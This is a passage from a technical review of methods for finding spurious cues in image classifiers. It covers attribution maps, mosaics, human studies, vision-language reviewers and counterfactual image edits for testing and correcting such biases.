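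The table shows how accurate people were over all three sessions, relative to the group without maps. A value of 1.34 means they were about 34% more accurate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
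| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

People using Grad-CAM predicted 84% of the biased classifier's answers in the last session, compared with 63% without maps. This is good evidence that ordinary people can detect a strong background bias from a few maps. None of the methods helped with the fox images.

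Colin and colleagues examined three possible reasons for the failure on foxes. Neither a standard measure of faithfulness nor the visual complexity of the maps explained it. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A map shows people where the evidence is but not what the classifier detects there. People who know that the classifier uses the background can predict how it treats a wolf on grass, but knowing that it uses a fox's ears helps little unless they also know which property of the ears matters.

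Low mosaic scores tend to draw attention to pairs of classes that look alike, and people may learn the least from attribution maps for those pairs. This is a serious difficulty for mosaics. The human figures in oil paintings are easier because a person can recognise a figure from its location alone. The cheek shield is harder because the classifier might respond to its outline, its rings or its colour. For lookalike pairs, a reviewer should treat the named cue as a guess until someone has tested it by changing it in a picture.

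The study also shows that the best method for scoring mosaics isn't always the most helpful one for people. SmoothGrad scored close to chance on most mosaics in the 2021 comparison but helped people in two of the three tasks. These tasks differed from the mosaic comparison because people saw one picture at a time and did not need to separate evidence for two classes in the same image. Still, it may be worth showing reviewers maps from a second method, even one unsuitable for ranking.

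### Biases that the reviewer does not expect

Participants in the husky task had only two obvious candidates to consider, the animal and the background, but a reviewer usually has no such short list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

They planted a signal in the training pictures of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In a collection of hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to all the pictures of children before puberty. To check whether a classifier had learned the signal, they added it to pictures that the classifier had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer changed to the class trained with the signal. They called a classifier "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and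 "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They then compared maps from both kinds of classifier, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Three comparisons matter for a reviewer. The numbers are for hand X-rays and four gradient-based methods.

- When the picture contained the tag, the maps of spurious classifiers matched an ideal map of the tag with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21.
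- When the picture did not contain the tag, the maps of spurious and normal classifiers had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth.
- When the picture contained the tag but the classifier was normal, the maps still matched the ideal map of the tag with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the second result that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. The numbers are less clear, because the researchers' own rule of thumb treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. The maps did change when the classifier was biased, but a reviewer normally has only one classifier and so cannot see the change.

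The third result is that a map can highlight a conspicuous object that the classifier ignores. A reviewer who already suspects the tag would take this false alarm as confirmation. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so its rate of false alarms may be different. Reviewers can easily run the same check on it by adding the suspected object to pictures and seeing whether Grad-CAM also highlights the object for a classifier trained without the bias.

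In the second part of the study, 200 people judged dog breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user, and influence functions, which find the training pictures that most affected an answer. The table gives the median ratings.

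| Explanation | Normal classifier, not told | Spurious classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Spurious classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious classifier, although the median rating fell from 4 with no explanation to 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Even with a warning, only the TCAV group's median rating was below the middle of the scale.

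Mosaics partly avoid the problem. Adebayo and colleagues advise map users to examine pictures that contain the suspected signal and to compute the map for the class linked with it, which normally requires knowing the signal in advance. A low-scoring mosaic with a shared bias meets both conditions without that knowledge, because the low score indicates an outer image that contains the signal, and the map already shows evidence for the right class. The reviewer still has to recognise the pattern, and can miss a blur in a mosaic as easily as in any other picture.

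*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some can reveal unknown spurious signals. But people may fail to use the necessary information even when a method's maps contain it, so a better result for the method does not guarantee that people using its maps will do better.

### Why biased-looking maps do not measure the bias

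Reviewers cannot reliably judge the severity of a bias by the number of maps that show it, as Tong and Kagal (2020) found in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*. They trained five AlexNet classifiers to distinguish doctors from nurses. Across the five training sets, the doctors ranged from all men to all women, and the nurses had the opposite proportions.

Before reading the maps, the reviewers listed the features that would indicate a gender bias: the face, head, hair, and headwear worn mainly by one gender. They counted a hijab but not a surgical cap, since men and women wear surgical caps equally. They then examined 200 Grad-CAM maps per classifier, 50 for each combination of job and gender. The accuracy gap in the table measures how differently a classifier performed for men and women, in percentage points.

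| Men to women among doctors | Accuracy gap | Maps that looked biased, out of 200 | Of these, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 19.4 | 38 | 19 |
| 3:1 | 3.7 | 40 | 13 |
| 1:1 | 2.0 | 32 | 7 |
| 1:3 | 9.2 | 36 | 8 |
| 0:1 | 25.9 | 38 | 14 |

The classifier with the largest gap had only six more biased-looking maps than the one trained on balanced data, a difference that chance could easily produce. Someone who saw only the balanced classifier's maps would have found 32 focused on faces and hair, and might have reported a substantial gender bias.

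Tong and Kagal also compared the groups by the share of biased-looking maps that came with wrong answers. This separated the classifiers better, correctly placing the two extreme ones above the rest, but it ranked the one with the largest gap second instead of first. A reviewer can therefore use maps to find a possible cue but should measure its effect from the classifier's scores or accuracy.

They also trained a basketball classifier with two biases at once, in favour of men and of red jerseys. Most maps highlighted the jersey and shorts, which made the gender bias hard to estimate. The same could happen in a mosaic where one cue is much stronger than another, so a reviewer who finds a convincing cue should look at the low-scoring mosaics that do not contain it.

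### Recognising that a cue is irrelevant

Even when people notice a cue, they may not object to it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's judgment of whether the situation was dangerous. They explained each judgment with five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, it meant the AI was using the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

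An instruction video told participants that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other pictures. Even so, 40 of the 59 participants rated the AI about the same whether the backgrounds matched or varied, while 14 preferred matching backgrounds and only five preferred varied ones. Participants did notice relevant features. When the person's distance from the tracks matched in all five pictures, the average rating was 60 out of 100, compared with 49 when the distances varied.

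In an earlier study of the same kind, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants often complained that the explanatory pictures were not precise enough, but never that they were too precise. Both studies used example pictures instead of attribution maps. Their participants also had no special knowledge of railway safety, so art experts looking at paintings might do better. Still, the results are a good reason to ask reviewers separately whether a cue is legitimate, because a reviewer asked only whether the explanation seems good may approve of a cue that should cause concern.

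Asking reviewers which map they prefer is a poor substitute for such a question. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people identified objects from the parts a map highlighted, then chose the map they thought gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. Both tasks are reasonable tests of whether a map is easy to read, but like the pointing game, they reward plausibility and can penalise a faithful map of a biased classifier.

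### Reducing confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and overlook evidence against it. Reviewers of mosaics are prone to it because they know the mosaics have low scores and so expect to find an error. Once someone has suggested human figures, reviewers can easily see every highlighted area in a painting as part of a figure. Almost any two pictures also have something in common.

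Colin and colleagues designed their experiment partly to avoid this problem, since liking an explanation does not help a person predict the classifier's next answer. The prediction test for human figures applies the same principle. Some other precautions take little effort, but they are suggestions and not part of the published procedure.

Several people should read the mosaics independently and write down their answers before discussing them. If the two art experts had each named human figures without hearing the other's opinion, their agreement would have been stronger evidence than a joint reading. Ideally, at least one reader should be someone who didn't help build the classifier or collect the pictures.

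Reviewers should not see the Focus scores, and the high- and low-scoring mosaics should appear in random order. Even then, a reviewer can often guess the score from the map. Reviewers can also be asked what the highlighted regions have in common before they learn the name of the target class. A reviewer who describes a round patch with rings before hearing the word "peacock" gives better evidence than one who already knew to look for eyespots.

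Control mosaics show how often readers find an error where there is none. They can be made from class pairs with normal scores, or from the maps of a different classifier that gives similar answers but was trained without the suspected cue. If readers report human figures as the cause in 12 of 20 low-scoring mosaics and 11 of 20 controls, they have probably described what the paintings depict rather than what the classifier uses. In the doctor and nurse study, the balanced classifier served as a control, and 16% of its maps looked biased even though its training data favoured neither gender.

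For each mosaic, reviewers can record whether they see a shared bias, a missing bias, both or neither, along with the cue they suspect, their confidence and the best alternative explanation. Disagreements should stay in the record because they point to mosaics that are good candidates for an experiment, where changing the picture could show which explanation fits better.

The percentage of agreement can be misleading if readers use one answer most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

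κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two readers choose only between "shared bias" and "no shared bias", and each reports a shared bias in 70% of mosaics. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the mosaics. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is only (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.29, out of a maximum of 1. Low agreement means that one person's reading is not enough. Even readers who agree can be wrong, because they may share expectations.

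### Vision-language models as first readers

Human review is slow, and each additional reader and control adds work. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) also criticises human searches for spurious features as subjective and prone to picking out features present only by chance. In its tests, removing the spurious attributes that an automatic method found improved accuracy on unfamiliar data about as much as removing those that people found, and sometimes more.

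A vision-language model, which takes pictures as input and answers in text, could describe the highlighted parts of thousands of mosaics before any person looks at them. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) tried this on single pictures. They used Grad-CAM to find the important regions, blacked out the rest, and gave the masked picture to a vision-language model with the classifier's answer. The model described what was visible and scored how well it supported the answer, from 0 to 5.

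The researchers scored 200 pictures themselves, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.71 with each other. GPT-4o mini's scores correlated with theirs at 0.54, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's at 0.50. When the models saw a coloured heat map over the whole picture instead, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.41. Different masking settings raised Gemini's correlation to 0.64, so some of the gap between models and people came from how the researchers presented the maps. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

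The researchers also read the models' descriptions and found 86% of GPT-4o mini's and 79% of Gemini's acceptable. This test is generous, because people may find a description more convincing when they haven't first had to describe the picture themselves.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained 31 classifiers of cats and dogs, some on ordinary pictures and others with a red dot in the top right corner of the cat pictures. Their system counted how often a classifier gave a wrong answer or received a low score from the vision-language model. This count correlated at 0.70 with whether the training pictures contained the dots. The dot is easy to detect because it is visible, artificial and far from the animal.

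For mosaics, the description is more useful than the score. The score measures plausibility (whether the visible region looks like the predicted class) rather than faithfulness. If a model is given an iguana's cheek with the label "peacock", it will return a low score, but the Focus score has already shown the mismatch. The reviewer needs a neutral description of the cheek to compare with the highlighted parts of other pictures.

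A vision-language model's labels may also reflect what is expected in a picture rather than what it shows. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how image generators work, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B labelled generated pictures that people had also labelled. In four of five experiments, it agreed with individual people about as often as they agreed with each other. In the fifth, it labelled as clear bats 53 of the 114 stick-like objects that people no longer recognised as baseball bats. As a result, the object was labelled as having lost its identity but kept its shape in 37.5% of the pictures by the model, compared with 87.5% by people.

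If the model made a similar mistake on a mosaic, it would identify every round patch as an eyespot. Hiding the target class from the model should reduce this risk, and running the model on control mosaics would show how often it still makes the mistake.

Other systems look for biases in a class as a whole. *DEXTER* (2025) generates pictures that strongly activate a class and explains in text what the classifier has learned. In one classifier, none of the five most important features for the class "dog sled" included a sled. A reviewer could check the biases suggested by such a report against the mosaics. The study with 100 people tested how well the generated pictures matched the features the classifier used, but not whether the reports helped anyone find a bias.

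For now, the safest approach is to have a vision-language model describe the highlighted regions and group similar descriptions, while people review a random sample of the same mosaics without seeing the model's answers. If kappa between the model and each person is about as high as between two people, the model can sort the remaining mosaics. The sample should include missing biases, because a model that receives only the highlighted regions gets no information about what an empty quadrant contains.

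## Testing a suspected bias by changing the image

If a reviewer suggests that human figures influence a classifier's predictions, attribution maps alone can't confirm it. To test this, researchers change the suspected pattern in an image, leave everything else the same, and run the classifier on both versions. If the pattern matters, the class scores should move in the predicted direction. The test doesn't use attribution maps, so a poor explanation method can't distort the result.

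### A matching test for each error

Testing a suspected shared bias means editing images of the outer class. Hiding the suspected pattern should lower the target class's score, and adding it to outer-class images that lack it should raise the score. Testing a suspected missing bias means editing images of the target class. Adding the usual pattern to an image that received little relevance should raise the target class's score, and removing the pattern from ordinary target-class images should lower the score.

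The table applies this to the published mosaics. The edits are suggestions.

| Suspicion | Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Human figures in oil paintings count towards "polychromed wood" (shared bias) | Paint out the figures, or add figures to landscapes | The score for "polychromed wood" falls, or rises |
| An iguana's cheek shield counts towards "peacock" (shared bias) | Cover the shield with ordinary scales | The score for "peacock" falls |
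| The classifier finds little evidence for "classroom" without tables (missing bias) | Add tables, or remove them from ordinary classrooms | The score for "classroom" rises, or falls |

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, ran both kinds of test on a classifier of skin lesions. In its training data, every picture of a benign lesion contained a colourful patch, and none of the malignant ones did. The classifier recognised 100% of benign lesions with a patch but 4% without one. It recognised 99% of malignant lesions without a patch and 0% with one. With "benign" as the target class, the patch therefore caused a shared bias in malignant pictures, and its absence caused a missing bias in benign ones.

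Few biases are this strong, and a weaker one may shift the scores without changing any answers, so it is better to record the scores, preferably before softmax. Suppose a painting scores 5 for "polychromed wood" and 7 for "oil on canvas", and hiding the figures lowers the wood score to 3. The answer is still "oil on canvas", but the figures had added two points to the wrong class's score. With only these two classes, the softmax output for wood falls from 12% to 2%. It would fall by the same amount if hiding the figures had left the wood score at 5 and raised the canvas score to 9, so the softmax output alone doesn't show which score changed.

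Any edit can disturb a classifier, so the test also needs a control edit of similar size that leaves the suspected pattern alone. Hesse and colleagues used such a control when they looked for patterns that suppress individual units in a network. In VGG19, the average response of a unit to its 100 most activating pictures was 2.98. A random patch in one corner reduced it to 2.68, and a patch with a suppressing pattern reduced it to 0.94. Inserting any patch could therefore account for about 0.30 of the total drop of 2.04.

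### Contextualized mosaics

Arias-Duart and colleagues tested the effect of backgrounds without editing the pictures. They used an image generator to make 150 pictures each of benches, fire hydrants, planes and mugs in typical settings. All the objects were green so that their colour would not identify the class. They then trained an AlexNet from random weights on 100 pictures per class and kept 25 per class for testing.

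They also generated pictures of the settings alone: a park for the bench, a clear sky for the plane, a road for the fire hydrant and a piece of wood for the mug. A contextualized mosaic places one object picture beside one of these context pictures. They paired each of the 100 test pictures with five pictures of each context typical of the other three classes, which gave 1,500 mosaics. For each combination of object and context, the table shows the number of mosaics, out of 125, in which the context's class scored higher than the object's.

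| Context | Class it suggests | Beside a bench | Beside a fire hydrant | Beside a mug | Beside a plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Plane | 44 | 18 | 80 | – |
| Park | Bench | – | 50 | 115 | 58 |
| Road | Fire hydrant | 14 | – | 9 | 0 |
| Wood | Mug | 22 | 38 | – | 28 |

For mugs beside parks, the paper's text reports a shift "towards the mug class" in 115 mosaics, where "mug" is apparently a mistake for "bench". The average scores support this reading. The researchers plotted the object's score against the context's score and measured the average's distance from the line where the two are equal. For mugs beside parks, this was 2.82 units, on the bench side. Multiplying by √2 converts this distance into a difference in score, so "bench" outscored "mug" by about 4.0 points on average. Fire hydrants were affected least, with the object's score still higher than the context's by about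 1.0 point beside parks and 3.6 beside the sky.

The mug results make it unlikely that the park effect occurs simply because any second picture confuses the network. A road beside a mug produced a higher score for the context's class in only 9 mosaics, compared with 115 for a park. A stronger control would run the same mosaics through a network trained on objects against white backgrounds, which could not have learned to associate parks with benches.

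The object pictures keep their own backgrounds, which also affect the result. Roads never won against planes, probably because the plane pictures already contained sky. The mosaics therefore compare a new context with an object and its old context together. Each combination also reuses the same 25 object pictures, so its 125 mosaics provide less evidence than 125 separate pictures would.

The experiment shows that contextualized mosaics can detect a strong reliance on context, but it doesn't show how common such reliance is. The network was small and was trained on only 400 pictures with predictable backgrounds. The researchers also fine-tuned a publicly available AlexNet, pretrained on ImageNet, on their own pictures, and it performed much better when the backgrounds changed.

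### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

Arias-Duart and colleagues checked these results by cutting out the objects and pasting them onto the context pictures. They made 25 pictures for each combination. The table shows how many the network assigned to the context's class.

| Context | Class it suggests | Context alone | With a bench | With a fire hydrant | With a mug | With a plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
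| Sky | Plane | 24 | 21 | 4 | 19 | – |
| Park | Bench | 25 | – | 22 | 25 | 24 |
| Road | Fire hydrant | 15 | 5 | – | 9 | 0 |
| Wood | Mug | 25 | 9 | 6 | – | 8 |

The network classified all 25 mugs in parks as benches. The same five combinations had the strongest effects in both experiments: parks with any of the three objects, and skies with benches or mugs. The network misclassified at least 19 of the 25 pasted pictures for each of these combinations, and at most 9 for any other.

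The results for contexts alone are weaker evidence, because the network had to choose one of four classes and "plane" is a reasonable choice for an empty sky. Calling a mug a plane, by contrast, is clearly a mistake. The wood results show why both tests are useful, since the network always classified wood alone as "mug" but usually didn't when another object was present.

Pasting often had a larger effect than the mosaics. The network classified planes as benches in 96% of the pasted park pictures, but scored "bench" above "plane" in only 46% of the corresponding mosaics, probably because the cut-out planes had lost their own sky. This loss also weakens the check. The network recognised only 65% of the objects against a white background, so some errors may come from removing the old background rather than adding the new one. Pasting each object onto a new picture of its own typical setting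 would show how many errors come from the removal.

Arias-Duart and colleagues considered the paste-in check impractical for most real pictures because somebody has to cut out the objects. Mosaics avoid that work.

### Why Grad-CAM missed the parks

Only this network's Grad-CAM maps for "plane" showed any hint of a reliance on context, and their strongest relevance was above the plane. The maps for "bench" mainly highlighted the bench, although parks had the strongest effect in the experiments.

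Even a faithful map could look like this. A map of a bench in a park shows what contributed most when both were present, while the experiments measured the park's effect without the bench. Suppose the bench adds 6 points to the score for "bench", the park adds 3, and no other class scores more than 2. Two-thirds of the relevance then belongs on the bench, and the rest is spread thinly over a much larger area. If the bench disappears, the park's 3 points still make "bench" the highest-scoring class.

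Grad-CAM may also have hidden the park. It gives each feature map a single average weight, which is only an approximation for AlexNet. If a vegetation feature counts towards "bench" near the edges of a picture and against it in the centre, the average could be close to zero, and the vegetation would vanish from the Grad-CAM map. Each position in AlexNet's last convolutional layer can also respond to a square 163 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, so relevance shown on the bench may partly come from the vegetation around it.

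Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that the averaging can also cause the opposite error, highlighting an area the network cannot use. They trained a network similar to VGG16 that could not use the bottom 24% of its input, and gave it pictures with one animal in the usable area and another of the same kind in the unusable area. On a scale from 0 (no highlighting in the unusable area) to 100 (highlighting only there), Grad-CAM averaged about 22. HiResCAM, a variant that weights each position separately, scored 0, but its maps also left blank a large area that the network could use.

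Arias-Duart and colleagues did not establish which of these explanations applies to the parks. Running HiResCAM on their network would be an easy way to check the effect of averaging.

Attribution maps are even less useful when the pattern the classifier relies on is missing from the image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to every training picture of a sheep and trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows. The model often classified sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in such a picture, and nothing in the map indicated that the square mattered.

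Bacha and George therefore looked for the cause in the training data. They calculated how similarly each training picture and the misclassified picture would change the network's weights, then mapped which pixels of the most influential training pictures produced this similarity. The maps highlighted the red square. For a missing bias, such maps could suggest what to add to the picture, and the editing test can show whether adding it restores the score.

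### When a classifier looks for only one class

A classifier may assign an image to a class without using any features of that class. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* added a ball to every picture of a cat and trained two networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNet, to distinguish cats from dogs. On pictures without balls, accuracy fell from 99% to 74% for EfficientNet and from 97% to 80% for MobileNet.

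They then ran a pixel-removal test on pictures that the networks classified correctly. In 100 steps, they replaced small regions with random values, starting with the region that the attribution map ranked highest, and averaged the fall in the network's output. A value near zero means destroying the highlighted regions barely changed the output. The table also gives the result of replacing randomly chosen regions.

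| Network | Class | Grad-CAM | LRP | Integrated gradients | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, trained with balls | Cat | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| | Dog | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| MobileNet, trained with balls | Cat | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| | Dog | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| EfficientNet, trained without balls | Cat | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Dog | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
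| MobileNet, trained without balls | Cat | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| | Dog | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

EfficientNet had apparently learned to classify images as "cat" if they contained a ball and as "dog" otherwise. Replacing a dog with random values didn't change the prediction, because the image still had no ball. Yet most of the relevance in the dog maps was on the dogs, about as much as in the networks trained without balls. The maps looked convincing even though the features they highlighted had almost no effect on the prediction. MobileNet's result was less clear, with values for dogs only slightly above those for random removal.

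The networks trained without balls also relied mainly on one class, the dogs, so this can happen without a planted bias.

A low value in this test can also mean that the map ranked the wrong pixels first. When EfficientNet classified cat pictures, removing the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM lowered the output by only 0.12, but removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered it by 0.72. The result for dogs is more reliable because all the methods gave similar results.

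This complicates the search for missing biases. The classifier may not need the dog even when the dog receives a lot of relevance, and it may still predict "dog" when the dog quadrant has no relevance. For such a class, adding or removing dog features may change nothing, so the useful test is to add the other class's cue, in this case a ball beside the dog. The missing bias is in the cat pictures without balls, so it is important to test both classes before deciding what is missing.

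Hesse and colleagues found a similar problem in a small network that distinguished pictures with a green pixel from pictures without one. For "no green pixel", integrated gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels, even though these were equally common in both classes. The real reason appeared only when the researchers computed the map for "no green pixel" on a picture that contained a green pixel, which received negative relevance.

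They recommend computing a class's map on pictures of other classes to find such evidence. A mosaic already does this if the explanation method produces negative relevance and the user keeps it. Hesse and colleagues also found that features important for one dog breed in a ResNet-50 often responded less when patterns from a related breed were present. A target image may therefore lack evidence for its class because it contains something typical of another class. Before concluding that the classifier needs tables to recognize a classroom, one could also hide anything in the image that resembles a kindergarten.

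Removing small regions works badly for testing backgrounds. In a second experiment in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, the training pictures showed apples only in front of apple trees. Removing the most relevant regions from apple pictures lowered the networks' output by 0.01 to 0.07, while removing random regions lowered it by 0.13. The trees filled so much of the picture that enough evidence remained after each removal. Testing a cue that is spread across the picture requires replacing the whole background.

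### When an edit misleads

An edit can leave traces that affect the classifier. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) therefore first checks whether pasting alone changes a classifier's answers, and measures the effect of backgrounds only with classifiers that pass this check. *PRISM* (2025), a method for editing medical images, uses a similar control. Its image generator reconstructs a picture without any requested change, and the classifier's scores should stay almost the same.

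These checks are necessary because artefacts are hard to detect automatically. In *EditInspector* (2025), a purpose-built method detected significant artefacts in edited pictures with a balanced accuracy of 64%, and GPT-4o reached 65.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The two made different mistakes, so combining them might help, but it is safer to have a person look at the edited pictures as well.

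A new background can also hide the object or add a distracting one. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes a test of a seal detector in which researchers placed each of 44 seals in 15 environments. The detector missed the seal in 6.4% of the 660 pictures, but in 31.8% of those set on a beach. Sand, rocks or snow occasionally obscured the seals, so a miss did not always mean the detector relied on its usual background. In some other settings, the detector labelled parts of the new background as seals. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each background.

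A classifier may also rely on several cues at once, which makes the result of an edit harder to interpret. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) examines a portrait classifier that used both hair colour and sex. When an edit changed only one of these, the other still pointed to the original class, and the classifier's answer changed only about half the time. Someone who looked only at the answer could easily conclude that the edited cue did not matter.

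Testing is harder when either of two cues is enough. If a classifier recognises benches that are wooden or on a beach, changing the material of a wooden beach bench may not affect the score. Comparing four versions of the picture solves this: the original, one without the wood, one without the beach, and one without either. If only the last version changes the score, either cue was enough on its own.

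*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* reports that its AI agent found both cues in four of five classifiers that required them together, but in only one of five that accepted either. For the bench classifier just described, the agent concluded that the cue was traditional park benches in natural settings.

### Edits made by image generators

Image generators can make changes that would be difficult to paste in, such as a different facial expression or softer light. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, developed a system called Detect that uses such changes to look for spurious features. It relies on StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal controls, many of which affect one visible property. To examine a classifier that recognises whether people wear glasses, Detect works as follows:

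1. Generate a face and record the classifier's score.
2. Estimate how sensitive the score is to each of the generator's controls, and keep the most influential ones.
3. Change one control at a time, in the direction that should reduce the classifier's confidence.
4. Keep the changes that lower the score by more than 40%.
5. Ask a vision-language model whether the change affected the glasses. If it usually did not, label the control as spurious.

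Chen and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. Both were more than 99% accurate at recognising glasses, so test accuracy did not reveal how differently they responded to changes in the image. After excluding controls that mattered for only one face, the researchers counted 415 influential changes for the ResNet, of which 86 (21%) were spurious, and 168 for the transformer, of which 113 (67%) were spurious. The ResNet responded to details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer responded more to lighting and face shape.

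The percentages depend on what counts as irrelevant. The list of spurious features for the ResNet included the style of the frames, which many people would consider part of the glasses. StyleGAN's controls are not fully independent, so adding glasses may also slightly change the eyebrows. Chen and colleagues ignored these side effects when a change clearly affected the glasses. Their approach also requires a generator that can produce the right kind of picture and a judge who knows the subject. For dog breeds, they did not trust a general vision-language model to decide which features were relevant.

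Other recent methods are designed to keep the edits small. *FiRe* (2026) stops at the first version of a picture that changes the classifier's answer. One of its tests removes pacemakers, which had served as a shortcut, from chest X-rays. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets the user switch named concepts on or off and uses a mask to confine the change to relevant regions. It also preserves correlations between features, which makes the pictures more realistic but could be a disadvantage when the purpose is to separate two features that usually occur together.

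FiRe and Detect search for changes that affect a classifier, so they can suggest causes that no reviewer had thought of. When a reviewer has already named a cause, the edit used to test it should be chosen before anyone sees its effect on the score. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each edit ideally change only one concept.

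Image generators also have biases. When the self-reflective agent asked for "a person wearing a tie", its generator almost always produced a man, which makes it hard to test whether a tie classifier relies on men. The agent often got around such failures by editing a real photograph. When the researchers replaced half of its requests with blank ones, the agent detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials.

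The researchers also checked five of the agent's findings on real photographs. The table shows three of these findings, with average scores for pictures with and without the suspected cue. CLIP is a model that matches pictures with text, and YOLOv8 is an object detector.

| Model and object | Suspected cue | Generated, with and without | Real, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.23 |
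| CLIP, scientist | Laboratory | 0.22, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.07 |

Generated pictures and real photographs showed an effect in the same direction in all five cases, but its size differed. For pedestrians, the difference was twice as large in real photographs, while for teachers it was less than half as large. Generated pictures can therefore confirm that a cue matters, but they don't reliably measure how much. The real photographs are also an imperfect standard, because those with and without a crosswalk show different streets and people.

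## Adjusting the training data and checking the retrained model

Once an edited picture has confirmed that a pattern affects the class scores, the next step is to change how often the pattern and the label occur together in the training data. For a shared bias, Arias-Duart and colleagues proposed adding target images without the pattern, such as peacocks whose eyespots are hidden, or outer-class images with it, such as iguanas with a clearly visible cheek shield. For a missing bias, they proposed adding target images without the usual pattern, such as classrooms without tables. They did not retrain a model to test these remedies, so evidence for them must come from other research.

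### Counting what each remedy changes

The two remedies for a shared bias have different effects. Suppose, for example, that the training data contain 1,000 images of peacocks and 1,000 of iguanas, and that a round spot appears in 900 of the peacock images and 100 of the iguana images.

| Training data | Spotted peacocks | Spotless peacocks | Spotted iguanas | Spotless iguanas | Chance that a spotted image is a peacock | Chance that a spotless image is a peacock |
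|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 800 spotted iguanas added | 900 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 800 spotless peacocks added | 900 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both added | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding spotted iguanas to the training data weakens the shared bias, where a spot counts as evidence for "peacock". Adding spotless peacocks weakens the missing bias, where the absence of a spot counts as evidence against "peacock", but the chance that an image with a spot shows a peacock stays at 0.9. For the museum artworks, the proposal was to add painted wood without human figures. By the same reasoning, adding oil paintings with figures would have been a more direct remedy.

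Part of each change comes from the class sizes. With 800 more iguanas, peacocks make up only 36% of the images, so any image is less likely to be a peacock, spotted or not. To separate the two effects, we can compare how common spots are within each class. At first, spots are nine times as common among peacocks as among iguanas (90% against 10%). Adding spotted iguanas reduces this to 1.8 times (90% against 50%), and adding spotless peacocks reduces it to five times (50% against 10%). If both classes counted equally in training, the chance that a spotted image is a peacock would be 0.64 with the extra iguanas and 0.83 with the extra peacocks. The extra peacocks therefore slightly weaken the link between spots and peacocks, but the larger number of peacocks hides this effect.

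Replacing images keeps the class sizes the same. If 800 spotted iguanas replace 800 spotless ones, 90% of both classes have spots, so a spot doesn't help distinguish the classes. But only 100 spotless iguanas remain, which may be too few to show what iguanas look like.

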